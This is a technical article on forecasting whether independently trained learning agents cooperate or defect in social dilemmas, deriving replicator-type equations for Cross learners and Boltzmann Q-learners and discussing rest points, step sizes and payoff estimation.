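# Using replicator dynamics to predict defection among independently trained AI agents

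## What is to be predicted, and the concepts it takes

The replicator equation is a differential equation from evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviours spread through a population. Under this equation, a behaviour that does better than the population's average becomes more common, and one that does worse becomes rarer. Since the late 1990s, researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, have used the equation to approximate how those programs' behaviour changes as they learn.

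One use is to forecast whether cooperation will last, collapse, come and go in cycles, or never arise when several agents each learn from their own reward in a social dilemma. In such a game, each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. The rewards alone do not determine the outcome. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 agents that met repeatedly and reacted to each other's last move. When all of them learned at the same speed, the population ended in unconditional defection. When learning speeds varied enough, it settled on a forgiving form of reciprocity with payoffs close to the best possible. Wolfe and Plotkin also describe earlier work by Imhof and Nowak, whose populations of imitators alternated between cooperative and uncooperative phases indefinitely.

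The question has become practical because AI agents now deal with one another on behalf of different people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives automated financial traders as an example, and adds that developers do not currently train language-model agents for strategic dealings with competitors. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that even capable agents, each rationally serving its own user, can produce a poor result for everyone.

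### Two games

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell below gives the agent's reward, then its partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises an agent's payoff by 2 if its partner cooperates and by 1 if its partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone. It gives each agent 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

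The donation game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a simpler structure. A cooperator gives up c and the other agent gains b, with b greater than c. Two cooperators earn b − c each, two defectors earn nothing, and a lone defector earns b while its partner loses c. Switching to defection raises an agent's payoff by c whatever its partner does, whereas in the table above it raises the payoff by more when the partner cooperates.

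An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions. In these games, the policy of an agent that remembers nothing is described by a single number, the probability x of cooperating. Against a partner that cooperates with probability y, cooperating earns 3y on average and defecting earns 1 + 4y, so defecting earns 1 + y more.

Each agent here learns independently, updating its policy from its own rewards and treating the other agents as part of its environment. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) contrasts this with joint-action learning, in which an agent watches the others' actions and estimates their policies. Independent learning takes little compute and works with any number of agents, but it loses the convergence guarantees that single-agent algorithms have. According to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation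 under Changing Rewards* (2026), independent learning often ends in mutual defection unless someone modifies the rewards.

### The replicator equation

Picture a large population whose members meet at random in pairs. Each member belongs to a type that always takes the same action. Write xᵢ for the share of type i, fᵢ for its average payoff against the current mix, and F for the average payoff of the whole population. Then

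dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − F).

The rate at which a type's share changes equals its present share times its payoff advantage over the average. Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation, and Schuster and Sigmund gave it its name, according to *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009). With only cooperators and defectors, and x as the share of cooperators, the Prisoner's Dilemma above gives

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x).

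At x = 0.5, cooperators earn 1.5, defectors earn 3 and the average is 2.25, so the share of cooperators falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. In the donation game, defectors always earn c more than cooperators.

The replicator equation can also arise from copying, without births or deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives it from a rule in which each player compares its last payoff with that of a randomly chosen other player and, if the other did better, adopts the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

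Bloembergen and colleagues apply the replicator equation to learning by replacing the population with a single learning agent. A type becomes an action, its share becomes the probability that the agent takes the action, and its fitness becomes the action's expected reward. A value of x = 0.4 then means that one agent cooperates 40% of the time, rather than that 40% of a population cooperates. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) also distinguishes selection, which works on populations, from reinforcement learning, which works on individuals. Treating the population as a single agent is more than an analogy for at least one learning rule, Cross learning, whose behaviour approaches the replicator equation as its steps shrink.

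Two agents need two equations, because each earns its reward against the other and not against copies of itself:

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + y)

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(1 + x).

### Rest points, stability and basins

A rest point is a state at which the equation predicts no further change. The one-population equation has two, x = 0 and x = 1, which differ in stability. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) defines a rest point as stable if every path that starts close enough to it stays close, attracting if every path that starts nearby converges to it, and asymptotically stable if both hold. From here on, "stable" means asymptotically stable.

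Universal defection is stable in this sense. Universal cooperation is a rest point only because no defectors are present to multiply. If 1% of the population defects, cooperation falls to one half in about 2.5 units of time under the equation. Starting from 0.1% takes about 3.7 units, so making the initial defectors ten times rarer delays the fall by a little over one unit.

Under the equation, an action whose probability is exactly zero also stays at zero. Most learning algorithms are designed to keep trying every action occasionally, so their equations need an extra term to account for this.

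The basin of attraction of a stable state is the set of starting states from which learning leads to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) puts these terms in the language of training agents, where a rest point corresponds to a converged run and a basin to the set of initialisations that share an end result. For two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the basin of mutual defection contains every pair of starting policies in which both agents defect with positive probability, however small.

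Starting points matter more when a game has several stable states. In the Stag Hunt, which Bloembergen and colleagues use for comparison, two hunters who pursue a stag together earn 4 each, a lone stag hunter earns 1, and hunting hare always earns 3. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than two thirds of the time. Two agents that both start out hunting stag more often than that end up hunting stag, and two that both start out hunting it less often end up hunting hare.

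A small change to the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why it matters which form of the equation one uses. Suppose a designer subtracts a fine of f points from the reward for every defection, so that defection is now ahead by 1 + y − f. If the fine is below 1, defection still earns more whatever the partner does, and if it is above 2, cooperation always earns more. Between 1 and 2, defection earns more only against a partner that cooperates often enough. With f = 1.5, the one-population equation leads to a stable mixture of half cooperators and half defectors. That mixture is not stable under the two-agent equations. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that with two separate populations, a rest point is asymptotically stable only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is its single best reply, and the half-and-half mixture is not one. Any small difference between the agents grows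 until the one that began by cooperating more always cooperates and the other always defects. Someone who applied the one-population equation to two separately learning agents would therefore predict an even mix of cooperation and defection, when one agent would actually end up exploiting the other.

### Training together and deploying together

All of this assumes that the agents are still learning. When agents train together, each one's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, change with rewards that depend on what its partners currently do. In this case, x and y can be the policies of two particular agents.

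Agents deployed together may meet just as often, but their weights are fixed. A language model negotiating for a customer can respond to earlier moves because they are in its input, but no reward from the negotiation changes the model. Its rule for choosing actions stays the same, so the replicator equation cannot describe it as a learner. The number of users who choose each agent may change, so the population reading applies again.

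Both situations can occur in one project. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers first trained agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, in social dilemmas. They then paired the finished agents with one another and with fixed opponents, such as one that always defects, and averaged the rewards over 256 games for each of eight training runs. A forecast of the training phase predicts how the policies change. The later scores measure how the finished policies perform against each other, and can be high or low whatever path training took.

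### Three sources of non-stationarity

Non-stationarity is change over time in the rewards or transitions that an agent faces. Proofs that single-agent learning converges usually assume it is absent. According to Garrido-Merchán, an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem exactly as long as the other agents' behavior stays fixed, which ends once they learn. The term covers three different things, which undermine a forecast in different ways.

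Partner learning is the most familiar case. As one agent changes its policy, the other's best response changes too, so the right action in the same observed situation varies over time. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives the usual name for this, the moving target problem. It makes learning harder for the agent, but it is no reason to distrust the replicator equations. The partner's policy y appears in the equation for the agent's policy x and has its own equation. Together, the two policies therefore follow a fixed law, even though neither agent faces a fixed environment.

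Lagging estimates are a more serious problem. The replicator equation uses what each action would earn against the partner's present policy, but many learners act on stored estimates. A Q-learning agent updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, so its estimate for a rarely chosen action can reflect how its partner behaved long ago. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, ran two such agents on the payoffs in the table above. From starting cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the agents seemed to settle on mutual cooperation and stayed there for about two million steps. Then cooperation broke down, and the run ended in persistent oscillations. The replicator-type equation that earlier researchers had used for Q-learning predicts that both agents will reach a cooperation probability of about 0.23 within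 a few hundred steps. The cooperation was metastable, meaning that it lasted a long time and looked final but eventually ended. To reproduce it, Goll and colleagues had to track the agents' four stored estimates, not just their two cooperation probabilities.

Outside change is a change in the game or the set of partners that isn't caused by any agent's learning, such as when a designer introduces a fine halfway through training or a new agent replaces an old one. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from partner learning, which can make an agent's surroundings shift even when the environment is constant. An equation with fixed payoffs doesn't account for a fine introduced later. The forecaster has to enter the new payoffs and restart from the agents' current policies, which may by then contain very little cooperation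 to grow from.

### What counts as a successful forecast

A forecast can succeed in four respects, and success in one does not guarantee the others.

The most obvious thing to predict is the end state, meaning the rest point or cycle the agents finally reach. A forecast can also give thresholds, the values of a fine, a temptation or a learning parameter at which the end state changes. In the example with fines, the thresholds are 1 and 2, and they are what a designer choosing a fine most needs to know. A forecast of the time scale gives the rough number of learning steps before cooperation collapses or recovers. The easiest thing to predict correctly is direction, which is whether cooperation will rise or fall from its present level.

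In experiments by Goll and colleagues, when the agents gave no weight to future rewards, the older equation predicted the wrong path but the right end state, since the learners finished near 0.23. At a weight of 0.8, it got both wrong. The replacement model predicts that, at the level of random exploration they used, agents that start out even slightly different will oscillate instead of settling once the weight exceeds about 0.75. The runs at 0 and 0.8 are consistent with this threshold but don't show where between those weights it lies. The model matches the overall time scale of the runs but not the moment at which any particular run changes course.

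Garrido-Merchán warns that reward can stay flat while the policies behind it keep rotating, so a curve of average reward may not show whether the policies have reached a rest point or a cycle. To score a forecast, the experimenter therefore has to record the action probabilities. The length of the run matters as much, because anyone who had stopped that two-million-step run halfway would have recorded lasting cooperation.

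## Deriving the basic forecast from Cross learning

Cross learning, which the economist John Cross proposed in 1973, is one of the simplest rules for learning from reward. The agent stores only its policy. After each round, it raises the probability of the action it just took, in proportion to the reward, and lowers the probabilities of its other actions so that they all still sum to one.

Let r be the reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let θ be the step size, a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far one round can move the policy. For an agent that cooperates with probability x, the rule is

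after cooperating: x becomes x + θr(1 − x)

after defecting: x becomes x − θrx.

A reward of 0 does not change the policy. With θ = 1, a single reward of 1 makes the agent repeat the same action forever.

The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma run from 0 to 5. Dividing them by 5 gives 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner. In the donation game a lone cooperator loses c, so the forecaster first adds c to every payoff. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, point out that payoffs need only be non-negative and bounded, provided θ is small enough, and that adding a constant does not change the limiting equation. The constant does make the learner's jump in each round larger, but the average drift stays the same.

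### The expected change in one round

Write E_C and E_D for the average rewards from cooperating and defecting against the partner's current policy. The agent cooperates with probability x, and x then rises by θE_C(1 − x) on average. It defects with probability 1 − x, and x then falls by θE_D x on average. The expected change is therefore

x · θE_C(1 − x) − (1 − x) · θE_D x = θx(1 − x)(E_C − E_D).

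This is θ times the right-hand side of the replicator equation. The agent's average reward is F = xE_C + (1 − x)E_D, so cooperation's advantage over the average, E_C − F, equals (1 − x)(E_C − E_D).

A single round can look quite unlike this average. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability 0.9 and θ is 0.01.

| Outcome | Probability | Change in x |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.81 | +0.0006 |
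| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 0.09 | 0 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 0.09 | −0.0090 |
| Both defect | 0.01 | −0.0018 |

The agent becomes slightly more cooperative in 81% of rounds, but the expected change is −0.00034 because one successful defection undoes fifteen rounds of mutual cooperation.

### The collapse in rounds

With the scaled payoffs, E_C − E_D is −(1 + y)/5, where y is the partner's probability of cooperating. Now count each round as θ units of time and let θ shrink towards zero. The small expected steps merge into a continuous path:

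dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + y)/5.

This is the earlier two-agent equation, except for the division by 5. Scaling the payoffs makes the collapse five times slower but does not change its path.

The path ends in mutual defection whenever both agents sometimes defect at the start, because each agent's odds of cooperating shrink towards zero. Under the unscaled equation, the logarithm of the first agent's odds, x/(1 − x), falls at the rate 1 + y. Since y lies between 0 and 1, this rate is between 1 and 2 whatever the partner does. The same holds for the partner's odds.

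Two agents that start with equal policies keep equal policies under the equation, so y can be replaced by x. Integrating then gives the time that cooperation takes to fall from a to b:

ln(a/√(1 − a²)) − ln(b/√(1 − b²)).

For a fall from 0.9 to 0.1, this is 0.725 + 2.298, or about 3.02 units. Multiplying by 5 for the scaled payoffs and dividing by θ = 0.01 gives about 1,500 rounds, and halving θ doubles that number.

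The bounds on the log odds also give a rough forecast for an agent whose partner follows some other path. The agent's probability of cooperating falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in about 1,100 rounds if the partner always cooperates, about 2,200 if the partner always defects, and somewhere in between otherwise. In the donation game, this time doesn't depend on the partner, because defecting always yields c more than cooperating.

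Many learning rules besides Cross learning give a forecast in the same direction. In *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm study a broad class of learners that add up what each action would have earned and turn the totals into probabilities. For all of these learners, the probability of any action that always earns less than some alternative falls to zero. The learner in this class that makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the totals follows the replicator equation.

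### What the small-step theorem guarantees

Using the average change to forecast an actual learner's behavior requires a proof, because the learner receives individual rewards, not averages. *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) provides that proof. *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design* (Norman, 2023), an economics paper about pricing algorithms, restates the theorem with its conditions. The theorem assumes that every payoff lies between 0 and 1 and that the learners and the equation start from the same policies. For any finite time t, as θ shrinks toward zero and the number of rounds m grows so that mθ approaches t, the learners' policies after m rounds converge in probability to the equation's solution at time t. This means that the probability of their differing from the solution by more than any given tolerance falls to zero.

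Bauer and colleagues prove a version that also covers a modified Cross rule. The older result they rely on shows that, over a bounded time, the gap between the learner's average policy and the equation's solution is at most proportional to θ, and so is the variance of individual runs around that average. Cutting θ to a quarter therefore halves the bound on the standard deviation between runs. In simulations by Bloembergen and colleagues with a step size of 0.001, pairs of Cross learners followed the predicted paths closely in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. At that step size, the collapse worked out above would take about 15,000 rounds.

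The result holds only over a bounded time. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) leaves out this restriction and says that the learner's trajectory converges to the replicator trajectory as the step size goes to zero, which could be misread as a claim about the final state. Norman warns that the learner and the replicator equation can end up behaving quite differently if the equation's path never settles. In rock–paper–scissors, for example, the path can circle indefinitely, and Bauer and colleagues note that Cross learners soon drift away from it. The path also circles in Matching Pennies, so the close match there is evidence only about runs of that length and step size.

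The theorem gives a stronger result for the Prisoner's Dilemma because the equation converges to mutual defection. A forecaster first decides how close to mutual defection counts as a collapse and how certain the forecast must be. The equation's solution comes that close in finite time, and if θ is small enough, the learners will have come that close by then too, with the required certainty. But θ has to be chosen after these requirements are set, and in an existing training run it is already fixed. The forecaster can't tell from the theorem whether that θ is small enough.

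### Learners that lock in

With a fixed step size, cooperation can become permanent by chance. Each round of mutual cooperation multiplies both agents' probabilities of defecting by 1 − 0.6θ. A long enough run of these rounds makes defection so rare that it may never happen again, and a Cross learner has no separate exploration to reintroduce it.

The chance that neither agent ever defects is the product of the probabilities of mutual cooperation in every successive round. For two agents that start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating, it is about 71% when θ = 1, 3% when θ = 0.1, and around one in a quadrillion when θ = 0.01. The total chance of ending in permanent cooperation is somewhat higher, since a run can also recover from an early defection. So the equation's forecast is wrong more often than not at the largest step size, but this kind of failure is negligible by θ = 0.01.

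This also explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Bauer and colleagues write that plain Cross learning would converge to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection is a strict Nash equilibrium, and Ianni, in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Throught Reinforcement*, gives the Cross model as an example of a rule that can fail to learn such an equilibrium. Bauer and colleagues' claim holds in the small-step sense, but Ianni is right about fixed steps, as the 71% shows.

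Bauer and colleagues remedy this by adding θM(c − x) to each update. The term pulls the policy towards a fixed mixture c, with strength M, so no action's probability can stay at zero. It also biases the end state. With c = 0.5 and M = 0.05, the equation for the scaled payoffs settles where both agents cooperate about 10% of the time. A smaller M moves that point closer to full defection but slows the approach. Sampling noise can still push a fixed-step learner out of the point's neighbourhood for a while, but the learner keeps returning.

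Large steps can also spoil a forecast even when chance plays no part. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three step-by-step models that all have the replicator equation as their limit. They test them on simple congestion games, in which an action's payoff falls as more players choose it. The replicator equation always converges in these games. A biological model of competition also converges, at any parameter value. A model of imitation can become unstable or chaotic when its steps are large, and the exponential rule described above almost inevitably becomes chaotic as its steps grow. The average step of Cross learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot overshoot, because even at θ = 1 it lowers the probability of cooperating by at most 40% of its current value.

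### When rewards can discourage

The theorem assumes that a reward never makes an action less likely. The working-paper version of the theorem by Börgers and Sarin also covers a case where the conditions for the replicator limit fail. The replicator process is still an important part of the limit in that case, but so is probability matching, which *Probability matching and reinforcement learning* defines as choosing an action as often as it is the best choice. If one action wins 70% of the time and the only alternative wins the other 30%, someone who matches picks the first action in 70% of rounds and wins 58% of the time, instead of the 70% they would win by always picking it.

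One way to get this effect is to give the agent an aspiration level, as Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, do. A payoff above the level reinforces the action and a payoff below it deters. Suppose the level is fixed and the deterring effect mirrors the Cross rule, so that a shortfall of s lowers x by θsx after cooperation and raises it by θs(1 − x) after defection. Repeating the earlier calculation gives an expected change of

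θ[x(1 − x)(E_C − E_D) + (1 − 2x)Q],

where Q is the agent's average shortfall, counting payoffs above the level as zero. The extra term pushes the policy towards one half for as long as the agent is sometimes disappointed. If exactly one of two actions wins in each round, and winning and losing lie equally far above and below the aspiration level, the learner settles at exact probability matching.

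In the Prisoner's Dilemma this can overturn the forecast. With the original payoffs and an aspiration level of 2, mutual defection gives each agent only 1, and this shortfall drives both to try cooperating. Mutual defection is no longer a rest point, and the equations for the two agents now have a stable rest point at which each cooperates one third of the time.

In the 2000 article, the aspiration level moves towards the payoffs the agent receives. This can keep the agent from being dissatisfied with even the best available action, but it also produces lasting departures from payoff maximisation. A forecaster therefore has to check the sign of the rewards that enter the update. Adding a constant is harmless only if every reward is non-negative afterwards. Subtracting the average reward breaks this condition, even if the rule is otherwise identical, because it makes below-average rewards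 negative.

### Measuring the payoff table

So far the payoffs have been given. In most training environments they are not, and the forecaster has to estimate them. This means choosing a small set of behaviours, switching learning off, playing every pair of behaviours many times and averaging each side's rewards. (Tables of this kind can also compare finished agents.)

Norman did this for 16 behaviours, which were all the deterministic rules that depend only on the previous round. Two simulated firms repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating meant colluding against customers. The payoffs were 0.4 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection, 0.5 for a lone defector and 0.1 for its partner. Norman simulated each pair of rules until its average payoffs converged, then let Cross learners choose among the 16 rules, treating a whole repeated game as one round of learning.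 At θ = 1, the 100 runs often ended in pairs of rules that were not equilibria. At θ = 0.01, almost all ended in grim trigger, which cooperates only if both sides cooperated in the previous round. When Norman subtracted a tax designed to remove the gain from colluding, the learners mostly chose to always defect.

If the table's only rows had been "cooperate" and "defect", the forecast would have been defection in the untaxed game as well. The forecast therefore depends on which behaviours are measured.

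In Norman's table, grim trigger earns 0.256 against a grim-trigger partner, and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, earns 0.253. The difference is sampling error. If the four possible opening histories are equally likely, both strategies earn exactly 0.25, because each pairing cooperates forever after a cooperative opening and otherwise ends in mutual defection.

An error of this kind matters when the true difference in payoff between two actions is small. With the earlier payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and a fine of 0.9 for defecting, defection is still ahead by 1.1 against a cooperator, but only by 0.1 against a defector. Overestimating the lone cooperator's payoff by 0.2 reverses the second comparison and changes the forecast from mutual defection to one agent exploiting the other. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, each cell needs about 800 games for a difference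 of 0.1 to be twice its standard error.

A forecaster who averages each action's reward over a whole run can predict the wrong direction of change, however much data the log contains. For example, if cooperation collapses during a run, half the logged rounds might come from early on, when both agents cooperated 90% of the time, and half from late in the run, when both cooperated 10% of the time. The average reward is then 2.46 after cooperating and only 1.72 after defecting. A forecast based on those averages would predict that cooperation grows, although defection earned a higher reward throughout the run. The error arises because most of the cooperative moves came from the early period, when partners usually cooperated. Comparing the two actions against the same partner behaviour removes the error, so the table needs a separate cell for each pair of actions.

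## Choosing the equation for Q-learners with smooth exploration

The payoff table is the same for every learning rule, but the equation for predicting behavior from it depends on the rule. Unlike Cross learners, Q-learners store an estimate of each action's value and compute their policy from those estimates. A replicator-type equation for Q-learners has been available since 2003. It gives the correct rest point, but for standard Q-learning it can mispredict the path the agents take and whether they ever settle at that point.

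### The learning rule

In a two-action game without memory, the agent keeps two estimates, or Q-values: Q_C for cooperating and Q_D for defecting. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it changes the estimate for that action only:

Q_a becomes Q_a + α[r + γ max(Q_C, Q_D) − Q_a].

The sum r + γ max(Q_C, Q_D) is the target, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards it. With α = 0.01, one round closes 1% of the distance. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to future rewards.

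In most applications γ matters because an action affects the situation the agent faces next. Here every round presents the same game, so the term with γ adds the same amount to both targets. Some researchers therefore set γ to zero in such games. Goll and colleagues keep it as a defining part of Q-learning, and mention that it is often interpreted as the agent's belief about the chance that the game continues. A high γ gives these agents no reason to cooperate, since neither can observe and respond to the other's last move.

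Boltzmann exploration turns the estimates into a policy:

x = 1 / (1 + e^((Q_D − Q_C)/T)).

Only the gap between the estimates matters, and the temperature T sets how strongly. If defecting looks better by 1 point, the agent cooperates 3% of the time at T = 0.3, 27% at T = 1 and 48% at T = 10. (Epsilon-greedy learners jump from one action to the other when the estimates cross, and need a different treatment.)

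### From two estimates to one equation

Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann rule gives

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (Q_C − Q_D)/T.

The left side is the log odds of cooperating, so an equation for the gap between the estimates is also an equation for the policy.

Suppose that in every round the agent updated both estimates, using the average reward each action would earn against the partner's current policy. Then Q_C would change at the rate α[E_C + γ max(Q_C, Q_D) − Q_C], and Q_D at the corresponding rate with E_D. Subtracting one from the other removes the γ term:

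d(Q_C − Q_D)/dt = α[(E_C − E_D) − (Q_C − Q_D)].

Dividing by T and converting the log odds back into a probability gives

dx/dt = αx(1 − x)[(E_C − E_D)/T − ln(x/(1 − x))].

The first term is the replicator equation multiplied by α/T. The second term, which comes from exploration, pushes x up when x is below one half and down when x is above it. This term grows without limit as x approaches 0 or 1, so no action's probability can reach zero.

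Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, introduced this equation. The title compares the reward term to natural selection and the exploration term to mutation. For any number of actions, Bloembergen and colleagues give it as

dxᵢ/dt = (αxᵢ/T)(fᵢ − F) − αxᵢ(ln xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ),

where fᵢ is the expected reward of action i and F is the agent's average reward. Readers who copy the formula from the preprint by Goll and colleagues should know that it leaves out the action probabilities when averaging the rewards. In that form the agent's probabilities would not keep summing to one.

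*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) uses another version, which multiplies the whole right-hand side by T/α. The paths and rest points stay the same, but one unit of time now represents T/α rounds, or 100 rounds when T = 1 and α = 0.01.

### Where the equation settles

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 + y more than cooperating. At a rest point the bracket in the equation is zero, which means

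ln((1 − x)/x) = (1 + y)/T,

and the same with x and y exchanged. The only solution has both agents cooperating equally often. It has no closed form, but repeated substitution finds it quickly. At T = 1, guessing x = 0.2 gives 1/(1 + e^1.2) = 0.231, putting 0.231 back gives 0.226, and the numbers soon settle at 0.227.

| Temperature T | Probability of cooperating | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
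| 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.227 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.18 |

Hussain and Belardinelli call such a point a quantal response equilibrium. Each agent plays a Boltzmann policy based on the correct expected rewards against the other's policy. As T falls to zero, the point approaches the Nash equilibrium of mutual defection, and as T grows, it approaches random choice.

The cooperation in the table comes entirely from exploration. Agents at T = 10 earn twice as much as agents at T = 0.3 only because they choose almost at random, and two random agents do better in this game than two defectors. The probability of cooperation doesn't exceed one half at any temperature. The formula is simpler in the donation game, where an agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(c/T)) whatever its partner does.

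Dividing the payoffs by 5 only slows Cross learners down, but it raises the rest point of a Q-learner at T = 1 from 0.227 to 0.43, because temperature has the same units as reward. Code that scales rewards before training therefore changes the forecast unless it also scales T by the same factor.

Exploration can also change which outcomes are stable. With a fine of 1.5 for defecting, two agents that follow the plain replicator equation end up with one exploiting the other. With the exploration term, each agent's log odds of cooperating move towards (0.5 − y)/T, where y is the other agent's probability of cooperating. Near the point where both cooperate half the time, a small rise in one agent's probability of cooperating lowers the probability the other moves towards by 1/(4T) times as much. When T is above 0.25, this response is smaller than the original change, so differences die out and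 both agents cooperate half the time. When T is below 0.25, differences grow, and one agent again mostly cooperates while the other mostly defects.

### The updates that never happen

The derivation assumed that the agent updates both estimates in every round, but standard Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action the agent took. An agent that cooperates with probability x updates Q_C in a fraction x of rounds and Q_D in the remaining 1 − x, so the average learning rates are αx and α(1 − x), not the α that the equation uses for both.

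For an agent that cooperates 1% of the time, with α = 0.01, the estimate for defecting moves most of the way to a new target in about 100 rounds, while the estimate for cooperating takes about 10,000. If the partner's behaviour changes in the meantime, the two estimates reflect its behaviour at different times. The γ terms no longer cancel either, because the agent adds them to the two estimates at different rates.

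Smaller steps bring Cross learners closer to their equation, but reducing the learning rate α does not do the same for Q-learners, because it slows both estimates by the same factor and one still lags just as far behind the other. Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, notes that earlier researchers also found the mismatch between Q-learners and their equation at small learning rates.

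The rest point stays the same, because an estimate stops changing on average when it equals its target, regardless of how often the agent updates it. The update frequency does affect how the agents approach the rest point and whether they return to it after a disturbance.

According to Goll and colleagues, Kaisers and Tuyls traced the mismatch to update frequencies in 2010, yet several later papers use the equation for Q-learning without mentioning the mismatch. Part of the confusion is over what "Q-learning" means. The learners that Hussain and Belardinelli define update every action's estimate at each step, using that action's expected reward against the partners' current policies. The equation suits those learners, but an agent that sees only the reward for its last action cannot make these updates.

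### Two algorithms that fit the equation

Kaisers and Tuyls changed Q-learning to fit the equation. Their version, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, makes larger updates to actions the agent takes less often. As Goll and colleagues describe it, the agent multiplies its learning rate α by β/π, where π is the probability of the action it took and β is a small constant. An action with probability π is then updated at rate αβ/π in a fraction π of rounds, so the average rate per round is αβ for every action. The equation therefore applies with αβ in place of α.

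The algorithm caps the multiplier at 1, because a very rare action would otherwise cause an enormous jump. It therefore matches the equation only while every action's probability stays above β. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1, two agents that start with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 never take either action less than 10% of the time under the equation, so β = 0.1 is small enough, though it makes learning ten times slower. At T = 0.3, the agents cooperate only 3% of the time at the rest point, so β has to be smaller.

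Bloembergen and colleagues report two independent proofs that frequency-adjusted Q-learners converge close to a Nash equilibrium in two-agent, two-action games, provided the temperature falls over time. These proofs do not apply to standard Q-learning.

The other option is batch Q-learning. The agents play K rounds without changing their policies, and then each one updates the estimate for every action it took, using that action's average result. With K = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. With a very large K, each agent samples both actions many times before every update, and the log odds of cooperating change by a simple rule:

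new log odds = (1 − α) × old log odds + α(E_C − E_D)/T.

Each update moves the agent a fraction α of the way towards the policy that suits its partner's current behaviour. Tuyls and colleagues' equation is the continuous-time version of this rule.

Goll and colleagues, citing work by Barfuss, say a good match needs batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds. Batches need to be this large partly because they have to include rare actions. An agent that cooperates 3% of the time has about a 22% chance of never cooperating in 50 rounds, and practically no chance of never cooperating in 1,000. If it cooperates 0.1% of the time, 37% of 1,000-round batches still contain no cooperation.

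*Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (Barfuss, 2020) compared batch sizes of 50, 500 and 5,000 in a two-state version of Matching Pennies and in a single-agent problem. The match with the deterministic equation improved with each increase, but 100 policy updates at the largest size took 505,000 rounds of play. Filling most of each batch with replayed experience reduced this to 5,100 rounds and worked well for the single agent. It brought no improvement in the two-agent game, because the method doesn't account for what the other agent does.

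At T = 1 and α = 0.01, agents learning the Prisoner's Dilemma need a few hundred updates to come near the rest point, which is more than a million rounds when each update uses a batch of 5,000. A developer who can choose the algorithm may accept that many rounds to get a predictable system, but a forecaster dealing with an existing Q-learner needs a model of the algorithm it runs.

### A model that keeps all four estimates

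Goll and colleagues left the algorithm alone and replaced the equation. Their model tracks both estimates of both agents and weights each average update by the probability that the agent takes the action:

Q_C becomes Q_C + αx[E_C + γ max(Q_C, Q_D) − Q_C]

Q_D becomes Q_D + α(1 − x)[E_D + γ max(Q_C, Q_D) − Q_D].

The second agent has the same two equations, with its own estimates and with y in place of x. After each step, the Boltzmann rule gives the new policies. The model is deterministic and short enough to run in a spreadsheet, but it does not reduce to an equation for x and y alone, because the same pair of policies can come from many sets of estimates, and those sets lead to different later policies.

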